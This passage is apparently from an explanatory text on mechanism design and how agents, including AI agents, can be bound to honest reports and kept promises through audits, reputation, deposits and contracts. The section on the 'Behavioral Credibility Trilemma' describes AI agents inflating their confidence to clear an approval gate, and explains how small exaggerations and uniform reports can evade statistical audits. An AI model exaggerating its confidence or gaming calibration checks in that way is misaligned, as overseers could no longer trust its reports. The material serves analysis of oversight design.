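With *d* = 0.6, the weakest agent must win at least 40 per cent as often as the strongest. In terms of the audit condition, *F* is 0 and *p* cannot reach 1, so an agent that would get nothing by telling the truth always has a reason to lie.

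With only a few agents, the best rule lets them make claims between a lower and an upper limit. The highest claim wins, and the designer draws lots to break ties. Agents above the upper limit therefore all have the same chance of winning, as do all those below the lower limit. With many agents, the two limits merge into one. The designer shortlists every agent that claims to be above it, adds some of the others at random, and draws the winner by lot. In the example, the designer must give each of the others roughly a 40 per cent chance of making the shortlist. Beyond a certain number, extra agents do not help the designer.

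The favored-agent mechanism treats the highest claims differently because the designer checks before it hands over the object and can give a liar nothing. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that the timing itself is not essential, since the two models would be equivalent if their designer could always recover the entire prize and had to pay for checks. So for a buyer of an AI agent's services, paying first and checking later is not necessarily a mistake if the buyer can get all its money back.

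### Evidence that only some agents can produce

An agent may be able to prove some claims about itself, or to fake evidence for only some claims. In the delivery problem, for example, an agent can produce a decoy letter on request but not a phantom one. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modeled this by giving each type of agent its own set of possible reports, and found that the revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only rules that make honesty an equilibrium, can then fail.

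Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restates their example, which we can picture as a decision about whether to hire a contractor. The contractor may be small, medium or large and always wants the job, but the designer wants to hire it only if it is medium or large. A small contractor can show its own papers or forge those of a medium one, but cannot forge those of a large one. A medium contractor can show its own papers or forge those of a large one. A large contractor can show only its own.

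The designer wants to hire a large or medium contractor but not a small one. It can do this by hiring any contractor that shows a large contractor's papers, which a medium contractor can forge and a small one cannot. This rule works only because the medium contractor lies. If the designer wanted every type to show its true papers, it would have to accept a medium contractor's papers, which a small one can forge.

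Green and Laffont showed that honest rules are sufficient if the possible lies are nested, meaning that if type A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C. The example violates this condition because a small contractor can pass for medium and a medium one for large, but a small one cannot pass for large. Strausz restores the principle by separating what an agent claims from what it shows. The designer asks the contractor for its size and tells it which papers to produce. A contractor that says it is medium must show the papers of a large one. A small contractor cannot produce these, so it no longer gains by calling itself medium. This makes honesty about size an equilibrium, although the papers may still be false.

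Even incomplete evidence can be valuable, because the designer does not have to compensate an agent for refraining from a lie it cannot tell. Nirvikar Singh and Wittman (2001) show that partial verification, combined with payments, may allow a buyer and a seller to trade efficiently in cases where Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that they could not if nobody could check their values.

### Will the auditor really audit?

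The rules for costly checks also rest on a promise by the designer. Suppose again that *g* = 10 and *F* = 40, each check costs 5, and the designer loses as much from a lie as the agent gains. If the designer checks one report in five, every agent is honest and the checks find nothing. Once the reports are in, the designer would rather skip the checks and save its money. In the favored-agent example, it already knows that C's report of 65 is true, so it would waste 2 by checking. A lender has the same reason not to inspect a borrower that reports a failure. But agents will lie if they expect the designer to skip the checks.

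Without a commitment, there is no equilibrium in which every agent is honest. Agents lie just often enough to make a check worth its cost, and the designer checks just often enough to leave them indifferent between lying and honesty. If the designer keeps the fines, each lie it catches is worth 50 to it, so agents lie 10 per cent of the time and the designer still checks one report in five. Its average loss is 1 per report, the same as with a commitment. If the fines go to somebody else, each lie it catches is worth only 10 to it, so agents lie half the time and the designer loses 5 per report. An auditor's threat to check is therefore more credible if the auditor keeps the fines, though this also gives it a motive to accuse honest agents.

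The designer may not need to commit itself when agents supply the evidence. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, compare a designer that commits in advance to how it will respond with one that looks at the evidence and then does whatever seems best. They prove that the second designer can do just as well in at least one equilibrium, under these conditions:

- The agents' types are independent of one another.
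- An agent's possible types agree about which outcomes are equally good, and differ at most in which direction they prefer. For example, some types may want a task that others want to avoid.
- The designer's payoff is a sum in which the weight on each agent's utility depends only on that agent's own type, plus a term that does not depend on anyone's type.
- Evidence is never false, any type that a piece of evidence does not rule out could also produce it, and an agent can present everything it has.

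Suppose a funding agency gives a grant to whichever researcher it thinks will use it best, and only some researchers can prove how good their projects are. Those with poor projects stay silent even if they have proof, so the agency judges every silent researcher by the average for the silent group. Committing in advance to a rule for awarding the grant would not help the agency. It still could not pick out the good projects in the silent group, because those researchers have no proof to offer. It could get researchers with poor projects to reveal them by promising a better chance of a grant than they would have if they stayed silent, but it wants to identify these researchers in order to give them a worse chance.

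This argument concerns evidence that agents present at no cost to the designer. Ben-Porath and colleagues also use the argument to calculate the best rules for some problems with costly checks, including a version of the favored-agent mechanism, but they caution that not all of their results carry over. In particular, a designer that must pay for checks still has a reason to skip them.

### How long a small exaggeration stays hidden

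A single check may reveal little about an AI agent's claim to be 90 per cent sure of success, because an honest agent would also fail one time in ten. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study agents that must report their confidence before they act, such as a coding agent that proposes a change to a program. A gate approves the action if the reported confidence is high enough. The agent receives a score for accuracy and a reward for approved work.

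The score is the Brier score, −(*r* − *o*)², where *r* is the reported confidence and *o* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. By itself, this score makes honesty the best policy. Under a gate with a fixed threshold, however, an agent whose true chance of success is *s* will exaggerate whenever

*w*<sub>A</sub>*R* > *w*<sub>C</sub>(threshold − *s*)².

Here *R* is the reward for the task, and *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>C</sub> are the weights on acting autonomously and on accuracy. If the threshold is 0.9 and the true chance is 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.04*w*<sub>C</sub>, so *w*<sub>C</sub> would have to be at least 25 times *w*<sub>A</sub>*R* to keep the agent honest. Smaller exaggerations are harder to deter with the score. If the true chance is 0.85, *w*<sub>C</sub> would have to be at least 400 times *w*<sub>A</sub>*R*.

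Lovén and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without human approval if some of the most useful actions fall below the threshold. Training that rewards both accuracy and autonomy can raise a language model's reported confidence even if the model does not consciously decide to lie. They also ran an experiment with 540 configurations in which a program selected the best-scoring of several model outputs. The results matched all five of their predictions, although they note that their estimation method inflated the largest effects.

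To detect an exaggeration of size Δ, an auditor can compare the reported confidence with the actual rate of success. Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of observations it needs is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the exaggeration quadruples the work. If the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest agent and a 5 per cent risk of missing a dishonest one, their formula gives these sufficient numbers:

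| Exaggeration | Observations |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 |

Claims of complete certainty are easier to test, because a single failure disproves them. The number of observations needed is then proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the claimed and actual success rates. An agent that claims to be certain but fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59 tasks.

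An agent can also pass this test while hiding the information the gate needs. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of success on half its tasks and an 81 per cent chance on the other half. If it always reports 90 per cent, its record will match its reports, and a gate with a 90 per cent threshold will approve every task, including those with an 81 per cent chance. Lovén and colleagues warn that common measures of calibration have this weakness.

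The model assumes that the designer commits to the approval rule before the agent reports, and that the designer sees whether each task succeeds. The agent's payoff consists of the accuracy score and the reward for approved work, with no extra fine for failing the statistical test. Detection alone therefore does not deter exaggeration. If an agent gains 1 from each exaggerated report and keeps its earlier gains when caught, and the auditor needs 600 observations to expose it, a one-off fine must exceed 600 to deter it.

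## Promises kept without an outside enforcer

Two agents that expect to meet again can hold each other to their promises without an outside party to impose fines or audits, because each can respond to a breach by refusing to cooperate later.

### The value of another round

Suppose A and B play the dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before. After each round, another follows with probability δ. Each agent promises to cooperate, but will defect in every later round if the other breaks its promise. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

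An agent that keeps its promise gets 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that breaks it gets 3 now and 1 in every later round. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

An agent that breaks its promise gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each later round. If δ is the probability that another round follows, the expected total loss is δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ is 1/2 and 9 when δ is 0.9.

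The agents must not know in advance which round will be the last. If they did, a promise to cooperate in that round would be worthless, and therefore so would a promise for any earlier round, as in Myerson's two-round dilemma. The agents need to remember only the previous round, however. An agent can carry out the whole strategy by cooperating only if both cooperated in that round, since each round of mutual defection then leads to another.

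Now suppose a breach comes to light only with probability *q*, and otherwise cooperation continues as if nothing had happened. The expected penalty falls to *q*δ/(1 − δ), which must still be at least 1, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

If *q* is 0.5, the chance of another round must be at least 2/3, which means an average of two later rounds instead of one. If *q* is 0.1, the chance must be at least about 0.91, which means an average of about ten later rounds.

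This calculation assumes that both agents know when a breach has been detected and that there are no false alarms. If honest conduct looked like a breach in one round out of 20, permanent retaliation would end cooperation after an average of 20 rounds, even if neither agent cheated.

### Bad equilibria and second chances

The folk theorem for repeated games extends this result. If the chance of another round is high enough, two agents can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each more than it could secure alone. In the dilemma, an agent can always secure at least 1 by defecting, so full cooperation qualifies. So does an unequal deal in which A always cooperates and B defects every third round, which gives A an average of 4/3 and B an average of 7/3. Tewolde and colleagues prove a narrower version for any number of players, in which enough repetition lets them sustain any outcome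 that they all prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the single game.

The theorem shows which deals can last, but it doesn't predict which one the agents will reach. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that always defects. But once cooperation is also an equilibrium, cheap talk can help in a way it couldn't in the single game, because the agents are more like Schelling's two diners, who only need to settle on a restaurant.

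Permanent retaliation has another weakness if the agents can talk after a breach. Once B has cheated, each agent gets 1 per round under retaliation but could get 2 by cooperating again, so B can propose that they start over, and A gains by accepting. But if B expects to be forgiven, it loses nothing by cheating and has no reason to keep its promise. Subgame perfection does not rule out the threat of permanent retaliation, because it requires only that no agent could gain by deviating alone, and here both agents would abandon the retaliation together.

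The agents can avoid this problem with a punishment that benefits the victim. After B cheats, B must cooperate for one round while A defects, and then both return to cooperation. A gets 3 in that round, so it would lose by forgiving B early. B gets 0 instead of 2, and if it refuses, it faces the same penance in the next round. B gains 1 from the breach and then loses 2 with probability δ, so the threshold is still 1/2. The agents also recover from an honest mistake after a single round. If they can pay each other, B could pay A slightly more than 1 to skip the penance, so the penance would have to last longer.

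### Changing partners

An agent may never meet a stranger again, so if the stranger cheats, other agents have to punish it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study a large population of players who are paired at random each round. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers replace them. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the running example, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

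Suppose players cannot change their names and everyone can look up who met whom and what each did. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if α, the chance that a player leaves after a round, is at most 1/2, the same threshold as before. In this equilibrium, players defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else.

A record of each player's defections must also show whom the player was facing and what that partner had done before. Suppose the record lists only defections, and C cheats another player and then meets A. If A punishes C by defecting, A's own record shows a defection, and later partners may punish A for it. A would do better to cooperate with C, but that would leave C's cheating unpunished.

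Tewolde and colleagues use a rule called Standing to sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer. Every agent begins as "good" and becomes "bad" if it defects when both it and its partner should have cooperated. Defecting against a bad partner doesn't harm an agent's standing. The rule supports cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium, but to apply it an observer may have to trace the histories of a partner's partners, and of their partners, back to the beginning. For records limited to each partner's own interactions, they prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, so the threat to punish may not be credible. More detailed records help in theory, but Tewolde and colleagues found that language models cooperated slightly less when given them.

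Punishing a cheat can also hurt the agent that does it, for example when it has to turn down a profitable contract with a known cheat. Every agent would then prefer to leave punishment to others. To prevent this, the population must be able to identify agents that let cheats off and treat them as rule-breakers too. Under Friedman and Resnick's rule, a player that cooperates when it should have punished becomes a target for punishment in the next round.

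### Returning under a new name

If players can change names freely, one can defect, discard its name and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. In principle, the others could deter this by all defecting forever after any defection, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. Punishing everyone for a shorter period doesn't help in a large population, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

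Friedman and Resnick show that players can still achieve a good deal of cooperation by making newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. A veteran that cheats and changes its name must pay these dues again. To keep the waste low, veterans collect dues only as often as they need to for deterrence, which is with probability 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)) when the population is large and mistakes are rare. In the running payoffs, this gives:

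| Average stay | Chance that a veteran collects dues from a newcomer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51% | 1.995 |
| 10 rounds | 58% | 1.947 |
| 5 rounds | 69% | 1.889 |

With fixed names, the average would be 2. The loss is small when players stay for a long time, but it grows as the share of newcomers in the population rises.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than the one in which veterans exploit newcomers. A breach gains 1, so a cheat who starts over must lose at least 1 on average. Real newcomers must bear the same loss, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The least wasteful way to impose the loss is to let veterans gain from it. When a veteran exploits a newcomer, the pair's total payoff falls from 4 to 3, whereas mutual defection would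 reduce it to 2. Friedman and Resnick give examples of similar customs. A seller on eBay may wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, and when *Magic* cards are traded, the trader without a reputation sends a card first.

A marketplace could instead charge for each name. The fee wastes nothing if the money goes back to the players, but a single fee may not suit everyone. Suppose players stay for 10 rounds on average, and a unit of money is worth 1 to a poor player but only 0.01 to a rich one. A rich player that gains 1 from a breach has a 90 per cent chance of staying to pay for another name, so the fee must be at least 111 to deter it. A poor player will not join at that price, because a whole stay among cooperators gains it only 10 more than mutual defection would.

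Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary only ever issues each person one certified pseudonym for a particular marketplace or forum. Players defect against anyone without a certificate, so a player that uses one in effect commits to keeping its record. This makes full cooperation, apart from mistakes, an equilibrium again.

The intermediary does not need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. The applicant creates a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one for signing messages and a public one for checking the signatures. The applicant disguises the public key and sends it to the intermediary with a signature that proves the applicant's real identity. The intermediary checks that the applicant has never had a certificate, then signs the disguised key. The applicant can then remove the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a key that the intermediary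 has never seen. Someone who borrows other people's identities can still get several certificates, and the scheme needs a reliable way to establish who applicants really are.

### Agents that can be copied, reset or retired

Friedman and Resnick wrote about human users of the internet. A principal that runs software agents can rename them as easily as those users can rename themselves, so a certificate for each agent would achieve little. The certificate has to be tied to something the principal cannot duplicate, such as its own legal identity.

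Copying agents creates a problem even when names are fixed. Suppose a principal normally runs one agent but launches 100 copies for a single round under the same good name. If they all defect, the principal gains 100 but afterwards loses only 1 per round, the same as if a single agent had defected. To deter the principal, the chance of another round must be at least 100/101, or about 0.99. A marketplace can guard against this by limiting how many deals a name may have open at once. If the copies share a name but belong to different principals, each principal keeps all the gain from its own breach, while the damage to the name affects them all.

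A reset matters most when it erases the victim's memory. Suppose A forgets everything between rounds with probability *r*, after which both agents start again by cooperating. B can then expect punishment only while A remembers, so permanent retaliation deters B only if δ(1 − *r*) ≥ 1/2, where δ is the chance of another round. If *r* is 0.3, δ must be at least 0.71. A public record solves this problem if A consults it and can still recognise B.

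Retiring an agent brings back the problem of a known last round. A principal that plans to shut down an agent on Friday has little reason to let it keep a burdensome promise that afternoon. The incentive to keep promises survives if a successor inherits the agent's name and record, because the principal then loses future business from a breach. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which a player that is about to leave can sell its name, which also gives it a reason to behave well to the end.

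The program behind a name can change without weakening the incentive to keep promises, as long as whoever decides how it behaves also bears the later loss from breaking them. An agent that maximises only the result of its current task does not meet this condition.

### Why people keep promises to strangers

People often keep their word even when they face no punishment and will never meet the other person again. Economists have tried to explain this by including something other than money in a person's payoff. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone.

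In an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg, player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go in and let player B choose between two options. B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had rolled. A purely selfish B would never roll, and an A who expected this would stay out. In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. The experiment also included sessions in which both players got $7 if A stayed out.

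| | No messages | Messages from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Staying out pays $5: A goes in** | 56% | 74% |
| **Staying out pays $5: B rolls** | 44% | 67% |
| **Staying out pays $7: A goes in** | 23% | 47% |
| **Staying out pays $7: B rolls** | 25% | 49% |

Across both sets of sessions with messages from B, 79 per cent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. Some of that gap may be because people who already planned to roll were more willing to say so, but this does not explain the difference between sessions with and without messages. When A sent the message instead, B was no more likely to roll.

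The promises were also worth believing on average. Going in gives A an expected $10 if B rolls, so going in pays when the chance of rolling is above 50 per cent in the $5 sessions and above 70 per cent in the $7 sessions. After a promise, B rolled 75 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, meant to rule out the possibility that B behaved well because the experimenters could see its choice. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

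To model guilt, Charness and Dufwenberg let τ stand for B's estimate of the probability that A assigned to B's rolling. B then believes that A expects $10τ and will be disappointed by that amount if B does not roll. If γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt, B rolls when

14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4.

A promise can therefore bind B by raising A's expectations. With a γ of 0.6, B would not roll if it estimated τ at 0.5, but would if a promise raised that estimate to 0.8. Charness and Dufwenberg asked the players to guess these beliefs and paid them for accuracy. In the $5 sessions with messages from B, the B players who rolled estimated A's expectation at 73 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent among those who didn't roll.

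This correlation doesn't show that the expectation caused the behaviour, because people who intend to roll may assume that others can predict it. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of having made a promise from the effect of the partner's expectations. He had 192 students chat in pairs before a random draw decided which of them, the chooser, would decide whether to roll. The choices paid the same as B's choices in the earlier experiment, but in euros. In half the pairs, the chooser was then switched to a new partner, knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat. The partners did not know whether a switch had taken place, so a promise from somebody else raised their hopes just as much as one from the chooser.

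For students who had promised to roll, the results were:

| | Rolled | Average estimate of the partner's expectation, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Same partner** | 73% | 0.80 |
| **New partner, who had a promise from somebody else** | 54% | 0.76 |
| **New partner, who had no promise** | 52% | 0.62 |

The students rolled 19 percentage points less often for a new partner who had received someone else's promise than for a partner who had received their own, even though their estimates of the partners' hopes did not differ significantly. If guilt about disappointed hopes explained the effect, the two rates should have been almost the same. Nor did the students roll significantly more often for new partners with high hopes than for those with lower ones. Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping their own word. His result is good evidence that expectations alone do not explain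 promise-keeping, but they may matter too. Students with higher estimates were still more likely to roll after he controlled for promises and switches, which could reflect guilt or the same tendency to assume that others can predict one's choice.

### What an artificial agent would need

Either preference can make a promise binding in a single dilemma, because it lowers the payoff from a breach. A fixed dislike of breaking one's word works like a penalty of the same size, so it must exceed 1. If B dislikes disappointing A, a breach lowers B's payoff by 2γτ, since A expects 2τ from cooperating and gets 0. If A moves first and cares only about its average payoff, it should cooperate when B is at least 50 per cent likely to keep its promise.

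An artificial agent would keep its promises, whether or not it feels anything, if its procedure for choosing actions gave a broken promise or a disappointed partner more weight than the gain from breaking its word. The people in these experiments gave up only 4 dollars or euros by keeping their word, yet more than a quarter of Vanberg's subjects who had promised and still had the same partner did not roll.

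An agent that prefers to keep its promises, as Vanberg's subjects did, must also recognise which promises are its own. His subjects did not treat a stranger's promise as binding on them. A copy, a successor or an agent that has lost its memory might treat an earlier promise as someone else's, unless its design requires it to honour everything promised under the same name.

Guilt aversion requires the agent to estimate what others expect and to care how much less they get. It offers little help to an agent that nobody trusts, because τ is then low and a breach disappoints no one. Charness and Dufwenberg give the example of poker, where players have no reason to feel guilty about bluffing because everyone expects it. Expectations are also private information, and a partner has a reason to exaggerate them if that makes the agent more generous.

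Finally, the other side needs some reason to believe that the agent has a preference for keeping its promises and that the principal will not train this preference away after the agent has made one. A long record of kept promises is weak evidence, because an agent that cares only about future business would build up the same record until a breach became profitable.

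## Payments, deposits and damages for breaking a promise

Agents that cannot tell whether a stranger likes to keep its word can still agree on what a breach will cost. Suppose A and B play the dilemma once, under a contract that requires an agent that defects alone to pay the other an amount *t*. If both defect, neither pays. The game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
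| **A defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases A does better by cooperating when *t* is greater than 1, and the same is true for B. With a payment of 1.5, both agents therefore cooperate and get 2 each, and neither has to pay.

The payment has to go to the victim. If a lone defector paid 1.5 to an outsider instead, then against a defector A would still get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Mutual defection would remain an equilibrium, alongside mutual cooperation.

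### How large a deposit?

An agent with no money can sign a contract to pay damages and then ignore it, so each agent may first have to leave a deposit with a third party. As with other penalties, the deposit must be larger when a breach is harder to prove. If the victim can prove a breach only with probability *q*, the deposit must exceed 1/*q* times what the agent gains by breaking the promise.

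Mistakes by the third party raise the required deposit further. Suppose it judges each agent separately and wrongly rules against an honest one with probability *f*. The deposit must then exceed 1/(*q* − *f*). When *q* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.1, this threshold is 2.5 rather than 2.

Deposits also tie up money. If this costs an agent 5 per cent of the sum, and the victim can prove a fraction *q* of breaches, a deposit of 1/*q* costs the agent 0.05/*q*, while it gains only 1 from cooperating. The cost exceeds the gain if the victim can prove fewer than one breach in 20, so the contract is not worth signing. Both agents must also trust whoever holds the deposits, whether a bank or a program that pays out automatically.

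### Promises that each agent makes alone

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely, and whose rights are clear, will reach an efficient outcome by contract. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, examined what happens when players can make promises without one another's consent. The players simultaneously announce what they will pay one another depending on what each of them does, and then play the game. The promises are binding, everyone knows the payoffs, and making promises costs nothing.

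In one example, two players decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth another 3 to each. Both players get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets −1 and the other player gets 4. If each player promises the other a payment of 2 for contributing, neither gains by holding back, so both contribute and the payments cancel out.

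But if B makes this promise, A can do better with a different one. A promises B slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including A's own. A no longer wants to contribute, because if it did, it would have to pay B more than half of the reward that B promised. B still contributes, because A's payment slightly exceeds the 1 that B loses by contributing alone. A ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, and B with almost nothing. The two promises that would have led to cooperation are therefore not an equilibrium.

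Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could obtain if it alone could promise payments. They prove that a two-player outcome can last only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. In the contribution game, each solo payoff is 3 but the players have at most 4 to share, so no outcome meets this condition.

In the running dilemma, one-sided promises can only just sustain mutual cooperation. If A defects and pays B slightly more than 1 to cooperate, A gets slightly less than 2. Mutual cooperation gives A exactly 2, so A has no reason to switch. If the payoff from defecting against a cooperator were 3.5 rather than 3, each agent could get almost 2.5 this way, and one-sided promises could no longer sustain mutual cooperation.

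A third player makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose A tries to bind itself by promising to pay B a large sum if A defects. B can cancel the effect by promising to give the money back. But if A promises the same sum to each of two players, either one would have to return twice what it received to cancel the effect alone. Jackson and Wilkie show that the third player can be a party with no other role in the game, much like an escrow agent. With its help, two players can sustain any efficient outcome that leaves neither worse off than in some equilibrium of the original game.

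Another remedy is to require consent. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that the players could sign a contract that rules out any further contracts between them. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) modelled the negotiations and found that, in all the equilibria they considered, two players reach efficient outcomes even if each can refuse to negotiate. With more than two players, outcomes can be inefficient if participation is voluntary, because a player may gain by staying out of the negotiations while the others agree to provide something that benefits everyone.

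The timing of promises may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie argue that it makes little difference whether players announce them simultaneously or in turn, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that one kind of efficient equilibrium survives more often when two players take turns.

### Contracts between learning agents

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) tested contracts between programs that learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. One agent proposed a contract that specified payments for particular actions in particular situations and could include a payment on signing. If every agent accepted, the payments became part of their rewards; otherwise, they played the original game. The paper's introductory example is the running dilemma with 3 subtracted from every payoff, and the contract makes a lone defector pay 1.5.

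Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame perfect equilibrium then maximises the agents' total reward, provided the agents can observe the full state of the game and the proposer has a wide enough choice of contracts. The proposer can keep everything above what the others would get without a contract, so it does best when the total is as large as possible. In the running game, A could require B to pay 1 on signing. Both would then cooperate, leaving A with 3 and B with 1, which is what B would get by refusing.

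The researchers acknowledged that this division can be unfair. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem, because the equilibria may then be inefficient. An agent may use one contract to steer the game towards a situation in which it could refuse the next without losing much.

They trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, extended to larger groups.
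- **Public Goods**, in which every unit that an agent invests returns 1.2 units, divided equally among the group.
- **Harvest**, in which apples grow back faster when there are others nearby, so eating too many now reduces later harvests.
- **Cleanup**, in which apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, which earns no reward.
- **Emergency Merge**, in which cars hold up an ambulance that loses 100 for each step of delay, while each car loses only 1.

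The researchers chose the form of the contract for each game, and the agents chose the amount. In Cleanup, for example, the agents could agree on a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward in all three group sizes. Agents that learned selfishly without contracts and agents that could only give each other gifts both did far worse. A gift requires no commitment in advance, so an agent whose partner has already cooperated has no reason to give one.

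Ordinary learning methods made poor use of contracts in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The researchers got better results by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts, so that they learned what each contract was worth, and then training them to propose and accept contracts. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, this method nearly always did at least as well as a single controller that learned to run all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where agents that learned separately did best because they had so much room that they rarely got in each other's way.

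The agents in these experiments could not avoid paying, because an accepted contract changed their rewards directly. The experiments therefore did not show whether learning agents would keep a contract they could break.

### Leaving for a fee

A promise that was worth making may later become wasteful to keep. A supplier may receive a much better offer, or the machine it needs may break down. In principle, the contract could state what each side owes in every such case. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives three reasons why this is hard for automated agents. Their principals may not foresee all the relevant events or be able to program them in. There can be too many combinations of events to list. And if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it to escape an obligation.

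Sandholm and Lesser propose a simpler contract, in which either side may leave at any time, without proving why, by paying the other a fee fixed in advance. They call this leveled commitment, because the size of the fees sets how firmly each side is bound.

In the worked example, a buyer needs a job done and a supplier can take only one job. Each may later find another partner. The lowest price the buyer will find elsewhere is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the highest price the supplier will find is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to receive 55. No fixed price suits both, since the buyer would not pay more than 50 and the supplier would not accept less than 55.

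Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with an exit fee of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the supplier. Each learns its own outside offer but not the other's, and the supplier decides first whether to leave. If the supplier stays, the buyer leaves when its outside price plus the fee of 30 is below 52.5. The outside price must therefore be below 22.5, which happens with probability 0.225.

One might expect the supplier to leave whenever its outside offer exceeds 72.5, since it would then have more than 52.5 after paying the fee. But if the buyer leaves first, the supplier can take the outside offer *and* collect 30. A supplier with an outside offer of *b* therefore leaves only if

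*b* − 20 > 0.225(*b* + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

which requires *b* to be above about 87.0.

Suppose the supplier's outside offer is 80 and the buyer's is 40. The supplier would get 60 by leaving, after paying the fee of 20, but it expects about 65.4 by staying, so it waits. The buyer also stays, and the supplier does the job for 52.5. Both would have been better off if the supplier had left. The supplier would have had 60, and the buyer would have paid 40 elsewhere and received the fee, for a net cost of 20.

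Leaving a contract can also cost the other party more than the leaving agent gains. Suppose the supplier has an outside offer of 90. It leaves and keeps 70 after paying the fee of 20, which is 17.5 more than the contract price of 52.5. If the buyer's best outside price is 95, the buyer pays a net 75 after receiving the fee, which is 22.5 more than the contract price.

Even so, both sides gain on average:

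| | Buyer pays | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 50 | 55 |
| **Binding contract at 52.5** | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| **Same price with exit fees** | 45.8 | 61.7 |

The buyer and supplier are jointly better off taking their outside offers only when the supplier's is higher than the buyer's. A binding contract keeps them from taking these offers at all, while without a contract they take them even when the supplier's is lower. Exit fees help them leave when leaving benefits them jointly and stay when it doesn't, though imperfectly. Their average joint gain, measured as what the supplier receives minus what the buyer pays, is 15.9 with exit fees, compared with 5 without a contract, 0 with a binding contract, and about 20.2 if they always made the best joint choice.

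The fees do not have to be exact. At the same price, if the buyer's fee is so high that the buyer never leaves, both sides gain from any supplier's fee between 2.5 and about 34. The buyer has too little security if the supplier's fee is below this range, and the supplier has too little freedom to leave if it is above.

Sandholm and Lesser also prove that, under fairly general conditions, exit fees can make both sides better off than a binding contract would. This holds, for example, when the supplier's outside offers have an upper limit and the buyer has some chance of finding a price below the supplier's average outside offer. They construct such a contract by raising the price slightly and setting the supplier's fee so high that it never leaves. They then set the buyer's fee so that, if the buyer leaves, the supplier can still expect to end up with the new price. The supplier can therefore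 expect to gain the small increase either way, and the buyer leaves only when the saving covers its fee.

The option to leave also saves computation. An agent can bid for a job after a rough estimate of its value and do the full calculation only if it wins. It can also bid for several jobs without checking that it could handle all of them at once.

### When committers spread

Researchers who study evolution have asked whether agents would start to use such agreements if no designer required them. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, modelled a population that plays one-shot dilemmas in random pairs. Their payoffs are 1 lower than the running ones. Agents tend to copy others that do better, and occasionally switch strategy at random. There are four strategies:

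- *Committers* propose an agreement to cooperate, at a set-up cost of ε. They cooperate if the partner accepts and refuse to play if it does not, in which case the partner gets 0, the same as from mutual defection.
- *Cooperators* accept every proposal and always cooperate, but never propose.
- *Defectors* refuse every proposal and always defect.
- *Fake committers* accept proposals and then defect, after which they must pay the committer compensation of δ.

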